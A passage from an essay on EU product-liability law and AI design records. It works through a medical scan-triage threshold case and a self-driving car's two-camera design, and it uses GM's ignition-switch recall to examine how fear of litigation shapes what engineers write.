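A patient's scan scores 64. Nobody opens it for three hours, and the patient suffers brain damage that earlier treatment would probably have prevented. The patient's lawyer shows that the bleed was visible and that the software did not flag it, and the court orders the company to disclose its design record.

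The record shows that a lower threshold caught more bleeds and that the company rejected it because customers complained. Without the record, the company could have argued that nobody can expect software to catch more than 93% of bleeds. The record also helps prove causation, since a threshold of 60 would have flagged this scan.

The company could still win. Under the Directive, a product is not defective merely because a better one exists. False alarms can also hurt people if they distract radiologists from other urgent scans. But the company recorded only the complaints and did not measure any delays, so it would have to look for evidence of delays after the injury.

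Now suppose the self-driving car company sells its two-camera car in Germany. The car enters a junction only if both cameras detect a green light. One day it stops at a green light because of glare in one camera, and a van hits it from behind and injures the passenger. Stopping at a green light looks like an obvious malfunction, so the court may presume a defect. The company's record reads:

> With one camera, the test car ran 9 of 30,000 red lights in low sun. When both cameras had to agree, it ran none, but it stopped unnecessarily at 60 of 30,000 green lights. We chose to require agreement because a side-on crash at a junction is much more likely to kill someone than a crash from behind.

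The company can use this entry to show that the car worked as designed and that the simpler design was more dangerous. Because engineers wrote it before the accident, it should be more convincing than an explanation from an expert the company hired afterwards. The passenger might reply that the car braked too sharply, a point the record does not cover.

Both companies admitted that their chosen design was worse in one respect, but the car company had weighed one danger against another, and the software company a danger against complaints.

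### Writing with a lawsuit in mind

After losing to the patient, the software company might tell its engineers to write less. The next entry could read, "We selected a threshold consistent with clinical workflow requirements." Or the company might list every conceivable risk so that nobody could accuse it of hiding one. Either approach would make the record less useful to engineers and inspectors.

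General Motors provides a well-known example of defensive writing. In 2014 it recalled about 2.6 million cars because their ignition switches could slip out of position while the car was moving, which turned off the engine and disabled the airbags. In a 2008 training presentation, which the American road-safety regulator made public, GM told employees to avoid words such as "defect" and "safety", and suggested writing "does not perform to design" instead of "defect". Anton Valukas, a lawyer GM hired to investigate, reported that some employees took no notes at important safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want any.

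This shows that fear of litigation can affect what engineers write, but not how often it does. GM was also subject to American rules, which usually let each side in a lawsuit demand more of the other's documents than it could in most of Europe.

GM's poor records also harmed the company. In 2006 one of its engineers approved a stronger switch but kept the old part number, so the change was hard to trace. GM's investigators spent years trying to understand why newer cars did not have the same problem. In 2013 an engineer working for the family of a woman who had died in one of the cars compared old and new switches and found the difference.

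Under the Directive, the court will presume a defect if the maker withholds an existing record. It is harder to deal with a maker that never wrote a record, since it has to disclose only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". If the head-scan company had written nothing about the lower threshold, the patient might never have learned that it tested one, and the company could have benefited.

Several things reduce this advantage. Where the AI Act requires technical documentation, a company that says it has none admits to breaking the law. A lack of records may also help the claimant show that proof is excessively difficult, which can lead a court to presume that the product is defective. The maker then has less evidence to rebut that presumption. Without its test results, the car company would have to rely on its engineers' memories of the two cameras.

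Leaving a known danger out of the records also helps a maker less under the Directive than in a negligence case, because the claimant does not have to prove that the maker knew of the danger. Tests of the finished product may be enough evidence. However, the Directive still allows claimants to sue for negligence under national law, where a note showing that the maker knew could decide the case.

The AI Act requires a provider to keep its technical documentation for ten years after the product goes on the market, and the right to compensation usually expires after the same period. But the limit is 25 years for injuries that take a long time to appear, so a company that destroys its files after ten years may have no records left to defend itself with.

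A lawyer would do better to advise the head-scan company to measure the harm on both sides of a trade-off before choosing than to advise it to write less. If the delays that false alarms caused other patients at 60 had been more harmful than the missed bleeds at 70, the record would have supported the company's choice of 70; otherwise, the company should have chosen 60.
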